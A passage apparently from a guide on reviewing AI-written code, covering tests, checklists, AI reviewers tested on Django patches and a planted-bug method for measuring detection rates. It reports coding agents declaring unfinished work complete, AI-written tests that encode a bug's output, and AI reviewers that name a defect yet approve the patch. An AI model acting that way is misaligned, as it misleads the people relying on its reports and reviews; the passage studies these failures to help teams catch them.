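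Eighteen programmers, mostly students, did security-related tasks with HiLDe and with an ordinary assistant that used the same model. They left an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 without it (p = 0.01). They also took longer to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, 76 seconds instead of 36. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the explanations, which could have taught people about risks they didn't know of. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which the model tended to write insecure code, so the benefit in ordinary work may be smaller.

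### Running the code

A program's behavior when run is more closely tied to its correctness than the confidence of the model that wrote it. But running `average_recent` on the two readings from the earlier example gives 7.5, a plausible temperature, so a reviewer will notice the bug only if they have worked out that the average should be 15.

A reviewer can start from the purpose of the change, pick an input that the code might get wrong, and write down the right answer before running or reading the code. For the sensor function, a list shorter than the window is an obvious choice.

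Automated tests do the same thing repeatedly, but an AI system that writes both the code and its tests can carry a mistake from one to the other. If it never considered short lists, it will probably test only long ones. If it did consider them, it may take the expected answer from what the code does:

```python
def test_fewer_readings_than_window():
    assert average_recent([10, 20], 4) == 7.5
```

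This test has a clear name, covers the critical case and passes, but it would fail if someone fixed the bug. A tester who had seen the request but not the code would be more likely to expect 15. However, a second person or AI system could misread a vague request the same way the first did, so a separate tester helps most when the request specifies what should happen if there are too few readings.

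Tests can miss a lot even when the code's author didn't write them. In the HiLDe experiment, 70 of 72 solutions passed the researchers' tests, although many were insecure. Every participant who stored passwords with the ordinary assistant's help did so unsafely. An agent's decision that its work is finished is even weaker evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes 1,750 runs by coding agents in which one model submitted a solution every time, but only 44% of its solutions passed an independent check.

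A better-known example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems whose tests people had screened for fairness. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, report that a stricter set of tests, SWE-ABS, rejected about 20% of the 30 best agents' solutions that had passed the original tests. But strict tests can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 solutions that SWE-ABS had rejected and reclassified eight as correct. In seven of these cases the test required a detail that nobody had asked for, and in the other the test was broken.

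Behavioural evidence therefore meets the first condition better than the other candidates, if the tests cover the right cases. It is less certain that reviewers use it well. Students in Wen and colleagues' study were misled by their own simple tests, and reviewers who rely on tests of AI-written code could make the same mistake.

### Checklists

A checklist doesn't show whether a particular change is correct, but it can make reviewers look for evidence that they would otherwise skip. Its effect probably depends on the questions on it. A reviewer of `average_recent` can answer yes to "Are the names clear?" from the code's appearance, but has to examine the division to answer "What happens if there are fewer readings than requested?"

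A checklist alone doesn't ensure that reviewers find most bugs. The students in Albayrak and Davenport's study all had one, yet they found only about a third of the planted bugs. Because nobody worked without it, the result doesn't show whether the checklist helped, hindered or made no difference. Testing that would require giving some reviewers a checklist about behaviour, others a checklist about style and others none.

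A specific question also works only for bugs its author thought of. A question about short lists would not help a reviewer notice that a function for saving readings returns `True` when the save fails.

### AI reviewers

Many teams now have an AI system review code changes before or alongside a person. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, a tool that marks the parts of an AI-written change that most need human attention. Its developers built it partly because existing AI reviewers commented too much on style and too little on correctness.

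Neat code could also sway AI reviewers. Shen and colleagues cite *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that superficial features can make an AI judge more likely to call code correct. If a team adds an AI reviewer because its people trust clean-looking code, the AI may have the same weakness.

Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 90 patches (proposed fixes) that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 passed the original SWE-bench tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' corrections. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the project and run code, but they couldn't see the tests or the official fix.

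| Model | Misses, low effort | Misses, medium | Misses, high | False alarms, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Sonnet | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Haiku | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

More effort reduced misses, but even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. Such a reviewer is still useful as a filter. If one patch in six is wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, 83% of patches are correct before review, compared with 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort.

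At low effort, Opus skipped its reasoning step in 18 of 90 reviews and approved all 18 patches, six of which were wrong. Across the study, 216 of the 232 rejections came with a demonstration, such as an input and the result it produced. A person can check a demonstration quickly, so it is a better reason to look closely at a patch than a verdict alone.

The models often described a defect and then passed the patch anyway. Of 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 named the behaviour that made it wrong, and 163 raised some specific concern about how the code worked. A team that reads only the verdict misses these warnings. It could have a person check every patch that draws a specific concern, but how much work this would add is unknown, because Shen and colleagues didn't count how often the models raised such concerns about correct patches they accepted.

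Passing some of these patches may have been reasonable. A Claude model later judged that the problem report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong patches, and did not require it for 32. Without those 32, the miss rates at high effort fall to 35% for Opus, 39% for Sonnet and 48% for Haiku. Those rates are still high, but they are based on only 23 patches, and nobody checked the model's judgements.

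The researchers did not vary the appearance of the patches, so the study doesn't show whether a clean look caused any of the misses. They did find signs of another shortcut. Given only the problem reports, Opus could reproduce 67% of the lines that appeared in the official fixes but not in the reports, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix and 31% when it could recall only part of it. Opus may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, much as a programmer may assume that a total followed by a division is a correct average. The problems whose fixes it remembered well may also have been harder to review.

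The details warrant caution. Two of the three researchers belong to a project that develops an AI review tool, although the results don't make such tools look good. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, also did the analysis and drafted the paper, and Claude models judged which reviews had named the defect. All the patches come from a single project.

### Measuring a team's own detection rate

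A team can plant bugs in code to measure how many its reviewers miss. Watching ordinary reviews is much less informative because few changes have known bugs. In a chapter on testing AI graders, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* illustrates this with 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A typical sample of 100 contains two defective items, so one miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

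The following procedure uses a private copy of the project, so that no planted bug can reach the product.

1. Choose about 40 small changes of the kind the team normally reviews, each with a description that states what the code should do. Without a clear statement of purpose, a reviewer who passes a planted bug may have a good defence, as the AI reviewers may have had for many of the Django patches.
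2. Plant one bug in each of 20 changes and leave the rest correct. The best models for planted bugs are ones that have previously got past the team's reviewers.
3. Polish all 40 to the same standard, with consistent formatting, good names and accurate comments.
4. Write a private test for each planted bug that fails with the bug and passes without it. Then check that every change passes the project's ordinary tests, since reviewers seldom have to judge changes that fail them.
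5. Give each change to one reviewer, with the usual tools and time limits. Tell reviewers that some changes have bugs, but not how many.
6. Ask reviewers to approve or reject each change and, if they reject it, to say where the bug is and what it does. A rejection for the wrong reason counts as a miss.

Suppose the reviewers find 12 of the 20 planted bugs. The measured detection rate is 60%, but with so few bugs it could easily have come out higher or lower by luck. The Wilson interval, which Shen and colleagues also use, gives a reasonable range for small samples:

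range = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.6), n is the number of planted bugs (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The range is 39% to 78%, so the team can't tell whether its reviewers miss a fifth of such bugs or three fifths. If the reviewers also raise false alarms on 3 of the 20 correct changes, the false-alarm rate is 15%, with a range of 5% to 36%. With 100 planted bugs and 60 found, the detection range would narrow to 50–69%.

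The formula treats the 20 results as independent. If they came from four reviewers each judging the same five bugs, the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives, because one unusually hard bug could produce four misses.

Reviewers who expect planted bugs are also likely to read more carefully than usual, so the exercise probably overstates their ordinary detection rate. Mixing the changes into the normal review queue would give a more realistic figure, but the team would need its reviewers' agreement in advance and a reliable way to stop anyone from merging the faulty code.

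The same changes can be used to test an AI reviewer or a new checklist, as long as nobody reviews the same change twice. One round is enough to reveal a very high miss rate, but showing a modest improvement would take hundreds of judgements, as in the experiment on tidy and untidy code proposed earlier.
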